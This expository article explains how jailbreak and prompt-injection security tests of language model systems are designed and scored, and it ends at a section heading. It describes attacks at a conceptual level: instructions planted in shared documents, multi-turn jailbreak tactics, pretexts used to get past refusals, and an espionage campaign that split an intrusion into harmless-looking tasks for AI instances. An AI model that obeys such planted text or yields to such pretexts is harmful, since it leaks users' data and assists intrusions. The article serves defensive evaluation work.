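# How Security Evaluations of Language Model Systems Test Conversations, Tool Use and Long Contexts

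## What a security evaluation of a language model system has to test

A security evaluation of a language model system tests whether someone can make the system do what its operator or user would forbid, and how often the attempt works. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and appending it to the sequence. The system is the model and the software around it, which may store a conversation, fetch documents, send email or run code. Many published evaluations use single-turn tests, each made of one prompt and one judged response. Deployed systems hold conversations, act through other software and process very long inputs, so a tester has to decide how much of that to reproduce.

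### Conversations and tool calls

A language model carries nothing over from one message to the next, although a chat feels continuous to the person typing. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, the interface is stateless, so the developer's software sends the full history with every request. If a turn is one message to the model and its reply, at the tenth turn the model receives the nine earlier turns plus the new message. OpenAI describes its interface similarly. Both companies can also store the history on their servers, which saves the developer some work but changes little for the model. OpenAI, for example, still bills every earlier token as input.

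The history can also include replies the model never wrote, and Anthropic lets developers insert such replies for Claude. A tester can therefore script nine turns by hand and test only the tenth. This is easy to run and repeat, but it doesn't show whether the model would have given the scripted replies. In a full multi-turn test, the tester sends each later message after the model's actual reply and may adapt it to that reply.

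All this text has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens that one request can use. Anthropic gives the size as one million tokens, or 200,000 in some cases. A request's context length is the amount of text the model receives at once. In a long session the application may have to shorten the history. Anthropic's *Context windows* recommends compaction, in which the server replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The model then works from the summary, which may not keep the original wording of an early instruction or warning.

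NIST (2025), the US standards institute's report on attacks against machine-learning systems, defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output and puts the results into the next prompt. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, called a tool call. Other software runs the function and returns the result to the model in a new request that also contains everything before it. This loop normally ends when the model answers without asking for another tool. The tool path is the ordered sequence of calls in one task, and the trajectory is the full record of the run, including its messages, calls, results and changes of state.

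### One request, from start to finish

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to summarise a shared document. The application sends the model a request containing the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), descriptions of the available tools and the employee's message. The model replies with a tool call for the file. The application fetches the file and sends a second request with the document's text added, and the model writes the summary. This process crosses several component boundaries, which are the points where one part of the system passes text or control to another.

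| Component boundary | What crosses it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| User to application | The request for a summary | The employee |
| Application to model | System prompt, tool descriptions, history, request | The developer, the tools' makers, the employee |
| Model to application | A tool call naming the file | The model |
| File store to application | The document's text | Anyone who can edit the document |
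| Application to model, again | Everything so far, with the document added | All of the above |
| Model to application, then user | The summary, or a further tool call | The model |

The file store is where a stranger's words come in. By the next step they sit in the same input as the developer's rules.

That mixing follows from how the models work. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the tool descriptions and the developer's instructions being combined into one system prompt. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a software library that runs such models, the library then converts the list of messages into a token sequence, often with special tokens to mark where the user's or the assistant's part begins. The chat is "still just a sequence of tokens". The markers help a model that has learned what they mean, but they are also tokens and don't block anything. *AgentSecBench*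 (Alpay and Alpay, 2026), a test framework for agents, expresses the same point as a formula, z = concat(I, O), where I is the trusted instructions, O is the untrusted material and the model computes its output from z as a whole.

In SQL injection, a similar attack on older software, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models may never have an equivalent defence, because a model has no internal categories of "instruction" and "data" and only predicts the next token. Training can make a model favour the developer's text over text in a document, but he thinks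 this only makes a successful attack less likely, so designers should also limit what a misled model can do.

Limits of that kind are outside the model. Alpay and Alpay separate annotation, such as a label that marks a passage as untrusted for the model, from enforcement, such as a filter that deletes the passage or a check that rejects a forbidden tool call. An assistant without an email tool cannot email the document to anyone, however badly the model behaves. Testing the model alone can therefore make a system look less secure than it is, and can also miss failures that exist only because the system has a file store.

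### Kinds of attack and kinds of test

A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user targets the higher-trust text in the same input. For example, the employee might write instructions meant to override the system prompt. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in material that the model will read, such as the shared document. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of indirect prompt injection.

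To test for a jailbreak, a tester usually sends a forbidden request and reads the answer. In an indirect injection test, the user makes an innocent request for a summary, and the assistant may write an excellent one but fail by sending an email along the way. Sending email is not harmful in itself, but it counts as a failure because nobody with authority asked for it. Only the trajectory shows that, so the tester has to examine it as well as the answer.

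Tests also differ in whether the attack changes. A fixed benchmark gives every system the same prompts or tasks. NIST lists several public ones, including HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for injection. In adaptive red-teaming, the attacker, a person or a program, revises each attempt based on the last result. The automated form that NIST describes uses an attacker model, a target model and a judge, and can run without human help. Whether a test is adaptive is separate from whether it is multi-turn, since an attacker can rewrite a single prompt fifty times, starting a new conversation each time, and a fixed benchmark can contain a scripted ten-turn conversation.

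### Counting successes

The usual result is the attack success rate, or ASR. If s of n attempts succeed,

ASR = s / n

Say a tester plants instructions in 100 different documents, asks for one summary of each, and finds that the assistant obeys the planted text 12 times. The ASR is 12%. Another 100 documents of the same sort would probably give a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. With p for the observed rate and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, is

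[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

which here runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. Had no attack succeeded, the interval would still have reached up to 3.7%, so a clean sheet on 100 tests is compatible with a failure in every 27 or so. The formula also assumes independent attempts. Ten documents tried ten times each would make 100 attempts too, but they would tell the tester a good deal less.

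A confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a medical example in which two-year survival with a new treatment is compared with three-year survival without it. That comparison could not show that the treatment is better, however many patients took part. The paper finds that comparisons of attack success rates (ASRs) commonly make this kind of mistake, comparing numbers that measure different things. An ASR therefore means little unless it is reported with the judge and attack budget used to measure it.

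The attack budget is the number of turns, retries and restarts that the evaluation allows the attacker. Suppose every document in the example had a 12% chance of success on each try, independently of earlier tries. With ten tries per document, the share that succeeded at least once would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. If instead 12 documents always worked and the other 88 never did, the share would still be 12% after ten tries. The single-try success rate is 12% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by retrying. NIST warns that evaluations may underestimate what actors with "more time, resourcing, or luck" can find.

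A judge is the person, program or model that decides whether a run counts as a failure. Simple programs are consistent but detect only what they were written to look for. Alpay and Alpay plant a unique marker string and check whether it appears in the output, so they don't need a second model to judge it. They also run each test with a harmless version of the document and subtract the rate at which the marker appears anyway. They acknowledge that this check would miss a secret leaked in different words, so although a hit proves a failure, a miss is only weak evidence that the run was safe. Model judges can recognise a paraphrase, but they make errors of their own. If a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 5% of safe runs, a true attack success rate (ASR) of 2% is reported as 6.7%, however many tests are run, and most of the reported "successes" are false alarms.

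The attack success rate also depends on which component boundary the judge examines. If the model proposes a forbidden action in 12% of runs and a separate check stops nine in ten of those proposals, the action goes ahead in 1.2% of runs. Both are valid attack success rates, 12% for the model and 1.2% for the system.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. It is needed alongside the attack success rate (ASR) because an assistant that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. The two rates do not add up to one, since a good assistant will summarise a poisoned document without obeying the instructions hidden in it. Refusals of ordinary requests matter most for usefulness, and a test set made only of attacks cannot measure them. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 247 papers on agent security, found ASR in 129 of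 them and refusal rate in 13.

### What the success rate leaves out

Suppose the office assistant has five tools and the tester wants to test every tool path of one to three calls, which gives 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 paths. All 100 tests in the example follow the same path, in which the assistant reads the file and answers. Coverage is the share of a defined set of test targets that the suite has exercised, so here it is 1 in 155, or 0.6%. This figure would be the same whether the ASR were 0%, 12% or 90%.

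ASR measures how often the chosen tests succeed, and coverage measures how much of the defined space they reach. Neither can replace the other. If a tester adds the missing 154 paths, the ASR may fall because many of them are hard to attack, even though the system has not changed. Full coverage can also mislead if the suite tried only one weak attack on each path. The coverage figure also depends on what is counted. Counting tool paths is one way to measure coverage, but it ignores the length of the conversation and the wording of the document.

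Researchers disagree about how to test these systems. Some would keep tests short and fixed, because models or versions can be compared fairly only on the same test under the same conditions. Others would test whole conversations and tasks, because they think serious failures come from the way messages, tool calls and stored state combine. Still others want evaluators to measure how much of the system their tests did not cover and report it next to the success rate. Much of the disagreement is about empirical questions: whether conversations expose failures that single prompts miss, whether a judge can assess tool use one call at a time, whether a long context weakens safeguards by itself, and whether higher coverage leaves fewer failures undiscovered. The answers affect what a developer should test and report before releasing a system.

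## The case for short, fixed tests

Short tests are attractive mainly because two people can run the same one and expect the same number. Research on attacks lacked this until recently. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier papers on automated attacks had used at least nine different evaluation methods, with so little overlap that nobody could rank the attacks. It also found that these papers had not standardised how many tokens the target model writes before the judge reads its answer, and that changing this number moved the attack success rate (ASR) by up to 30%. Two papers could therefore report quite different rates for the same attack on the same model because of this setting alone.

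A test with one prompt and one answer has few settings to hold fixed. A conversation adds the choice of who plays the user, how many turns to allow and what to do after a refusal. An agent test adds the tools, their descriptions and the files or databases they act on. Published papers often leave out these details. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Four papers on conventional fixed benchmarks averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. A single auditor did all the scoring in one pass, so another auditor might find a somewhat different gap.

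### HarmBench

HarmBench gave attack researchers a common test. It has 510 "behaviours", descriptions of things a model should not do, in seven subject categories including cybercrime, misinformation and copyright violations. Of these, 110 come with an image. The other 400 are text: 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that refer to an accompanying passage. One author tried to answer 20 of the passage-based requests by searching Google and could answer none, compared with half or slightly more for two older datasets.

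To score a model, an attack method g first turns a behaviour y into N test prompts, x₁ to x_N. The target model f answers each prompt with up to T = 512 tokens, always choosing the likeliest next token. A classifier c, usually a language model that Mazeika and colleagues trained for the job, returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c( f_T(xᵢ), y )

If the model always chooses the most likely token, without the randomness that chat products usually add, the same prompt should get the same answer when the test is repeated. The classifier counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, its code would not run, because otherwise an incompetent model would look safe.

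With all this fixed, Mazeika and colleagues could study what makes a model robust. They ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and found that larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones in the same family, but that robustness differed a good deal between families. They concluded that training data and methods matter far more than size. That would be hard to establish from free-form conversations, because each model's replies might lead the attacker to try something different.

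The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date. The paper's main text doesn't discuss what one-prompt tests miss, but this is fairly clear from the formula, in which the test ends after the classifier receives one answer. This holds even for attack methods that revise their prompts between attempts.

### AILuminate

MLCommons, an industry consortium known for benchmarks of computing speed, took a similar approach to general-purpose chatbots. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and specialised advice without a disclaimer. Half the prompts are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half secret so that developers can't tune their systems to them. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks outright and one who knows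 a few simple tricks, such as giving a false reason for asking.

Several language models judge each response together. The score S is the percentage of responses that violate the benchmark's rules, and most grades depend on the ratio S* = S / S_ref, where S_ref comes from the two best-scoring small open models. If the reference score is 2%, a chatbot at 1% or less gets Very Good, one between 1% and 3% gets Good, one from 3% up to 6% gets Fair, and anything worse gets Poor. Excellent requires 0.1% or less, whatever the reference score. The judging models flag too many harmless answers, but they do the same to the reference models, so using a ratio removes much of the effect on the grades.

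Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that single-turn tests leave out hazards that emerge through extended dialogue, risks that depend on context and the cumulative effects of repeated interactions. They also expect an expert who adapted attacks to one model to get substantially more violations. In a pilot study for the project, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of optimisation. Fixed prompts explain that gap better than short conversations do, and a single-turn test with an adaptive attacker could detect it.

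Later versions of AILuminate have added French and a separate jailbreak test, but no multi-turn conversations. In June 2026, MLCommons still described AILuminate as supporting "only single turn conversations" and excluded hazards that need a longer context. The jailbreak test is also single-turn. MLCommons had planned version 1.0 of that test for early 2026, but in June the results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, still showed the draft.

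The jailbreak test does show how a short design can isolate a cause. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers measure a model on ordinary prompts and again under attack, use the same judge both times and subtract. Across 39 text models the average safety score fell by 19.81 percentage points. The judge is poor, however. MLCommons reports that it passes 17.1% of violating answers and flags 29.7% of acceptable ones. If those rates hold equally in both conditions, then

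reported difference = (1 − 0.171 − 0.297) × true difference = 0.532 × true difference

False alarms at a constant rate cancel out in the comparison, but a real gap of 20 points appears as 10.6. If the judge makes more mistakes on attacked answers than on ordinary ones, the false alarms don't fully cancel. Short answers are easier to judge than long tasks, but they can still be hard to judge.

MLCommons handles agents in other projects. One of these, new in July 2026, involves multi-turn agent work, but it measures the performance of the computing infrastructure (Xu, 2026, writing for its co-developer Workato), not security.

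### Why component boundaries get less testing

HarmBench and AILuminate test how a model responds to a user's words. In the office assistant example, they would not cover the file store, the email tool or whatever passes between them and the model. Some HarmBench requests come with a passage of text, but unlike the shared document in that example, the passage is supplied by the user, and the request itself is harmful. The b3 benchmark comes closer to testing such an assistant because it tests a single model call taken from an agent's task. Cisco (2026), which sells security products, argues from paired tests of 15 models that single-turn benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who persist over several turns.

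To reach these boundaries, a tester has to give up much of what makes a short test convenient. Published sources document three of the difficulties: the number of combinations, variation between runs and judging unclear results. Cost, resets and the division of work between teams probably hold testers back too, though this is an inference.

The number of possible tool paths grows quickly as tasks involve more calls. With 20 tools and up to five calls per task, there are 20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 3,368,420 paths. A test set of 12,000 items, the size of AILuminate's secret half, could try about one in 280. Most of these paths make no sense as tasks, but someone has to work out which ones do. MLCommons' *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) says that trust in agents may require testing across thousands of tasks, and that "benchmarking has a scale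 problem".

They propose to save effort by testing in order. An agent must first show that it can do a task and stay within it, then that it protects confidential information, obeys its user and copes with unusual circumstances. Testers check whether it resists attack only after it has passed these levels. As of December 2025, they had looked at four tasks, including airline booking and running a vending machine, and none had moved past the preliminary research stage. They argue that an agent which fails the earlier levels is rarely secure anyway, which seems right. But companies can deploy an agent before it has passed those levels, and they then have no security result for it.

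The cost of a long run also grows faster than its number of turns, because the model receives the whole history again each time. If every message has 100 tokens and every reply 400, the model receives 23,500 tokens of input over a ten-turn conversation, against 1,000 for ten separate single-turn tests. Providers can reduce the cost by storing and reusing some of the processing. It is hard to check from the literature whether cost deters testers, because none of the eight agent papers in Ghaderi's audit disclosed it.

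An agent test changes the environment it runs in, so the tester has to restore that environment afterwards. McGregor and colleagues describe an airline benchmark with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. If the agent cancels a reservation in one test, the next test starts with an altered database unless someone restores it. Anyone repeating the work also needs an identical copy of the environment, and Ghaderi found that no agent paper fully identified the container image (the packaged software and files) that its tests used. This is evidence of poor documentation, but it doesn't show that resets deter anyone.

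Variation between runs is better documented. In a single-turn test, a tester can repeat the prompt and average the results, but in a conversation, a different reply changes what the attacker writes next, and by the fifth turn two runs may have little in common. For three of their four tasks, McGregor and colleagues report how often an agent passes four runs in a row. An agent that passes 90% of the time, independently on each run, passes four in a row only 66% of the time. They judged that agents for telephone support still failed too often by this measure, and noted "extreme variance" on the vending machine task. These tests measured ability and involved no attacker. Detecting rare security failures takes many more runs. If an attack works in 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

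Partial success is hard to score, even for a careful judge. HarmBench's rule that an attempt counts works for text, but it is less clear how to score an assistant that follows a planted instruction to open a private file, then stops and warns the user. Scale Labs, whose MultiChallenge benchmark tests ordinary conversational ability, left out difficult examples because its automatic judge could not assess them reliably. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, 2026) later describes changing the judge and revising about 54 tasks, partly to reduce ambiguity. The judge's limits thus shaped what went into the benchmark, and there is little reason to expect security tests to avoid the same problem.

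Different teams may also be responsible for different components. One company tests its model, another writes the email tool, and whoever combines them may assume that both have done the necessary testing. The evidence that this leaves anything untested is thin. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* presents jailbreak, agentic and multimodal work under separate headings, with a dedicated workstream for agents, but this shows only how one organisation divides its work.

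### What the research literature covers

Researchers have not ignored these boundaries. Of the 247 papers that Ling and colleagues surveyed, 209 dealt with tool execution in some way. The threats they study are another matter, as attention is very uneven. A paper can count under more than one heading here:

| Threat | Papers, of 247 |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 142 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 86 |
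| Unsafe user instructions | 43 |
| Malicious tools | 34 |
| Data exfiltration (sending private data out) | 31 |
| Memory poisoning (corrupting what an agent stores for later use) | 24 |
| Coordination failures between agents | 14 |

Researchers have studied the boundary between a tool and the model a fair amount, but the boundaries between an agent and its stored memory, or between one agent and another, much less. Four-fifths of the papers concern a single agent. Coverage of settings is also uneven, with 93 papers on web browsing, 34 on financial tools and 28 on healthcare.

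ASR is the usual measure. Only 22 papers report utility, or how useful the agent remains under its defences, while 8 report delay and 7 report cost. Agent researchers also haven't settled on a common test like the one HarmBench offered for jailbreaks. AgentDojo, the most reused benchmark, appears in 30 papers and InjecAgent in 11, and no other agent security benchmark appears in more than 4. Ling and colleagues also find that current benchmarks concentrate on short tasks in which an attack takes effect immediately.

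These counts measure what researchers have chosen to study, and Ling and colleagues warn against reading them as a ranking of real dangers. About two-thirds of the papers are preprints, and the survey has no figures on how much different readers would agree on the labels. A rarely studied threat could still be serious. Corrupted memory, for example, may do nothing until the agent uses it in a later task, so a test that ends with the first answer would record a pass.

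## The case for testing whole conversations and tasks

People who misuse language models sometimes keep trying after a refusal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes an attacker linked to China who asked Google's Gemini model to identify weaknesses in a computer system the attacker had already broken into. Gemini declined. The attacker then claimed to be a contestant in a hacking competition, got useful help and reused the pretext in later requests.

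That case supports adaptive testing more than long conversations, because the second request might have worked as well as an opening message. Longer tests have a clearer advantage when no single message reveals the attack. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports prompts that look benign alone but work as jailbreaks inside a conversation. With tools, harm may come from the order of permitted actions. The office assistant may be allowed to read the payroll file and to email people outside the company, so a judge who saw either call alone would have no reason to object. But if the assistant reads the file and then sends an email, it may have leaked everyone's salary.

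Attackers have already used this kind of division. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation against about 30 organisations, and the attackers got into a handful of them. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers' software split each intrusion into technical tasks for separate instances of Claude, and each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The attackers also lied about who they were, but Anthropic eventually detected them through their sustained activity. A judge who read one instance's whole conversation could also have missed the attack, because the instances doing the work didn't have the wider plan.

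Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that in most of the cyber operations it covers, AI carried out or coordinated the work rather than only answering questions. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such misuse is. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has since introduced a benchmark of harmful tasks that divide into individually harmless steps.

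### How to build a multi-turn test

Write x for the user's messages and r for the model's replies. After k turns the stored history is

hₖ = (x₁, r₁, …, xₖ, rₖ)

and the model f replies to the next message with rₖ₊₁ = f(hₖ, xₖ₊₁). In a scripted test, someone writes every x in advance. In an adaptive test, a person or an attacker model a writes each message after reading the conversation so far, so that xₖ₊₁ = a(hₖ). A stopping rule ends the conversation, and a judge then reads some or all of it.

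| Choice | What a tester can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted messages and replies | How different models respond to an identical history | Whether a model would ever have reached that point |
| Scripted messages, live replies | Whether a model's own earlier answers lead it into a failure | What an attacker would have tried after a refusal |
| Adaptive messages | What a persistent attacker can obtain | Whether a better score reflects a stronger model or a weaker attacker |
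| Stopping at the first success | How many turns the attack needed | Whether the model would have noticed and recovered |
| Stopping after a fixed number of turns | Later recovery or further failures | What one more turn would have produced |
| Judging the last reply only | The final outcome, cheaply | A failure at turn 4 followed by a refusal at turn 10 |
| Judging the whole trajectory | Harm spread over several replies or tool calls | Anything that happened in another session |

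Stopping rules vary a lot. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models against multi-turn attacks, lists seven test protocols. One allows ten rounds, and another allows seven turns and three chances to go back and retry. All seven count a conversation as a success for the attacker if any turn succeeds. This is sensible because the attacker still has what the model wrote before a later refusal. But it also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge scores each reply separately and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, independently each time, it will flag about 40% of ten-turn conversations in which every reply is safe (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

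*CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, is a fairly complete example of an adaptive design. One model plays a user and is told to press on a particular safety point. The tested model receives its assigned character and the conversation so far, with no hint of what is being tested. A third model reads the whole dialogue and, if it finds a failure, must cite the replies responsible. The testers generate 1,300 new dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven. With that many, a difference of more than about four percentage points between two lengths is unlikely to be due to chance.

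### Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks

The best-known evidence for this view is a 2024 paper, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced testers to attack four defences through a chat interface. Each defence protected a version of the same small model, Llama 3 8B. The targets were 240 behaviours from HarmBench, excluding its copyright behaviours.

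Each tester had at most 30 minutes per behaviour. If the first tester got only part of a harmful answer, a second started from scratch without seeing the first attempt. A reviewer checked each claimed success, and a rejection could lead to a third tester and a second reviewer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, then checked every reply in the conversations that the reviewers had approved. It rejected between 6% and 12% of those conversations, depending on the defence, so the human success rates are probably underestimates.

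| Defence | ASR, human testers | ASR, six automated attacks combined | ASR, best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (from its developers' paper) | 0% (from its developers' paper) |

The combined column counts a behaviour as broken if any of the six attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues summarise their result as an ASR above 70% against defences that had reported single-digit rates under automated single-turn attack. That summary fits LAT and CYGNET, but not RR, where people succeeded about half the time, or DERTA, which the automated attacks had already broken fairly often.

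The ranking of the defences matters more for the argument about short tests. CYGNET did better than RR under automated attack but worse under human attack, so someone choosing between them on the automated scores would have picked the one that people broke more often. Li and colleagues advise against directly comparing CYGNET's rates under the two kinds of attack, because its developers may have used a different system prompt.

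The published dataset, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks, contains 2,912 prompts from 537 conversations in which the jailbreak succeeded, or about 5.4 prompts per conversation. It omits the models' replies and some sensitive material. Because it also omits failed attempts, it can't be used to calculate how often a given approach succeeds. Replaying the prompts against a newer model is a scripted test, even though the original attackers adapted their prompts to the model's replies.

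It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from conversation itself. Of the successful HarmBench attempts, 91.62% took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues never limited their testers to one message, an experiment they suggest for future work. The comparison also replaced automated attacks with human testers, who could choose between three temperatures (settings for how random the model's output is). Human skill may explain part of the gap, since *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that people consistently outperform automated methods in evaluations of leading models. In that paper's own contest, with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, competitors adapted their attacks without conversing with the model, by submitting one text at a time, watching the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revising.

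Defences have also changed since 2024. In *TRACE*, which shares only its short title with the paper above, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for signs of manipulation across the whole conversation before each reply. Its average ASR on seven multi-turn attack benchmarks was 14.5%, against 31.4% for the best rival defence and 74.9% for the undefended model. It didn't achieve this by refusing everything, since it still complied with 93.3% of requests on tests for excessive refusal. The training conversations came from five attack frameworks, so the defence may do less well against other kinds of attack.

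### SafeDialBench

Hiring people to attack every new model is expensive. The benchmark *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, ICLR 2026) instead recorded human-led conversations once and replayed them to 19 models. Its 4,053 dialogues, in Chinese and English, have three to ten turns each and are set in 22 scenarios such as healthcare, employment and sports. They cover six safety dimensions: fairness, legality, morality, aggression, ethics and privacy. "Ethics" here means self-harm and abuse, while "morality" covers non-violent wrongs such as deception.

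Annotators played the user and one of three models played the assistant. The annotators adapted each message to the last reply while following one of seven attack types, which the paper calls scene construct, purpose reverse, role play, topic change, reference attack, fallacy attack and probing question. When Cao and colleagues test another model, they give it the recorded dialogue as its history, regardless of how it would have replied, so the test is scripted and the earlier messages don't adapt to the model being tested.

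A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10 on three abilities: identifying the risk, handling it safely and staying consistent under pressure. The lowest-scoring turn sets the score for the dialogue,

S = min(s₁, …, s_K)

and a score below 7 counts as a successful attack. The main judge is GPT-3.5 Turbo, with Qwen-72B as a second. On 100 dialogues, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with five human experts 81% to 82% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. On the simpler question of safe or unsafe, it matched the human verdict in 95% of cases. Qwen-72B gave broadly similar results.

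Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest ASR, at 69.6%. It is much less clear which model was safest. The conference abstract names Yi-34B-Chat and GLM4-9B-Chat, but ChatGPT-4o has the lowest ASR in the main text, and an appendix lists it among the vulnerable models. In repeat runs on 300 dialogues, which left out ChatGPT-4o, Yi-34B-Chat had a higher ASR (57%) than QwQ-32B (49%). These inconsistencies may be partly due to the cut-off score of 7. In the main comparison, the average scores of all 18 models lie between 6.6 and 8.4, so a small change in scoring can move many dialogues across the cut-off. All these models are now old, so the benchmark's design is of more lasting interest than its ranking.

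Scores under the fallacy attack moved up and down over the first three turns, then fell clearly after the fourth, with the largest drops in ethics and aggression. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the accumulated context. A simpler possible explanation is that the annotators were steering towards a harmful request, so later messages asked for worse things. Annotators could also end a dialogue early once the attack had clearly worked or failed, so the dialogues that reached turn 5 are not a random sample.

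### Objections and replies

Testing whole conversations with people takes a lot of time and money. A first attempt at all 240 behaviours in the 2024 study could take testers up to 120 hours per defence, before any second attempts or reviews. Li and colleagues accept that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and say that an analysis with equal budgets might give different results. They also point out that a real attacker usually wants only a few harmful answers and can spend far longer than 30 minutes on each. They hope that others will use their dataset to build automated attackers that work over several turns. *M2S* (2025) instead condenses recorded conversations into single prompts.

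Automated attackers are cheaper but can stray from their objective. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that, during development of its multi-turn test, the attacker model gradually abandoned its objective in long conversations. A low ASR from such a test might mean only that the attacker stopped trying, rather than that the target resisted. *ADVERSA* also uses three judges to show where they disagree, although its pilot had just 15 conversations.

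Whole-conversation tests are harder to defend on repeatability. Even *AMT-X* (2026), which argues for adaptive multi-turn attacks, grants that fixed single-turn sets allow strong comparisons between models. SafeDialBench shows that replaying dialogues can recover much of that repeatability. Across three runs of its 300-dialogue subset, the standard deviation of each model's attack success rate was three percentage points or less. Adaptive tests can't be made that stable, but testers can fix the judge, turn limit and number of retries, which all affect measured success according to *MT-JailBench* (2026).

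The remaining objection is that simulated users don't behave like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had 451 people play the user in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike, and they rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones, and they exposed different failures from those real users encountered. The first paper recommends checking simulators against people, which brings back some of the expense of testing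 with people.

Neither study involved attacks. In a jailbreak test, a harmful answer is still the model's own output even if the simulated attacker's messages were unnatural, but a person might have succeeded where the simulated attacker failed. In an indirect injection test, a simulated user who is too agreeable may approve an email that a real employee would have questioned.

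## The case for measuring how much has been tested

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that a system resists attack, or only that its testers tried few kinds of attack. Readers can't tell which from the ASR alone, whether the tests were single prompts or whole conversations. Advocates of coverage measures therefore want testers to report coverage, or how much has been tested, alongside the ASR.

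Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, a study of prompt injection, put the argument as an inequality. Let C be all the classes of injection technique, and S the classes that a test suite includes. Let R_c be the share of scenarios in which the system survives a determined attacker who may use only class c. An attacker needs just one class that works, so robustness depends on the lowest of these survival rates, and

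min R_c over S ≥ min R_c over C

A system's worst-case robustness is its lowest survival rate across all classes. If a system survives in 95%, 90% and 40% of scenarios for three classes, its worst-case robustness is 40%, but a suite that omits the third class gives 90%. A suite overstates worst-case robustness unless it includes the class where the system does worst.

Adaptive attackers don't necessarily solve this. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. It withstood the attacker in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one technique, turn injection. The general attacker apparently used this effective technique too little.

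They also cite ASPIRE, a testing system that reports both coverage and attack success rate. One version of its search, which kept returning to whatever had already worked, succeeded in 45.5% of attempts and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. Another version, which looked for untried kinds of attack, succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. The choice of measure can also change which defence looks best. PI-Guard lowered ASPIRE's success rate more than two rival defences did, but it removed a smaller share of the distinct vulnerabilities than MELON did (12.5% against 18.8%).

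Public benchmarks cover few kinds of attack, even taken together. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks from 932 papers into a grid of four attacker goals by six kinds of technique. HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo have no cell in common and together cover at most six of the 24. None of the three tests attempts to disrupt a service, for example by making a model produce far more text than it should.

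The 25% depends on how Iyer and colleagues drew the grid. One of the six cells covers information theft through indirect injection, which InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test. Yet Iyer and colleagues place no published attack in that cell, because they classify nearly all indirect injection as tool hijacking. A different grid would give a different percentage, though probably not a high one.

### Coverage in conventional software

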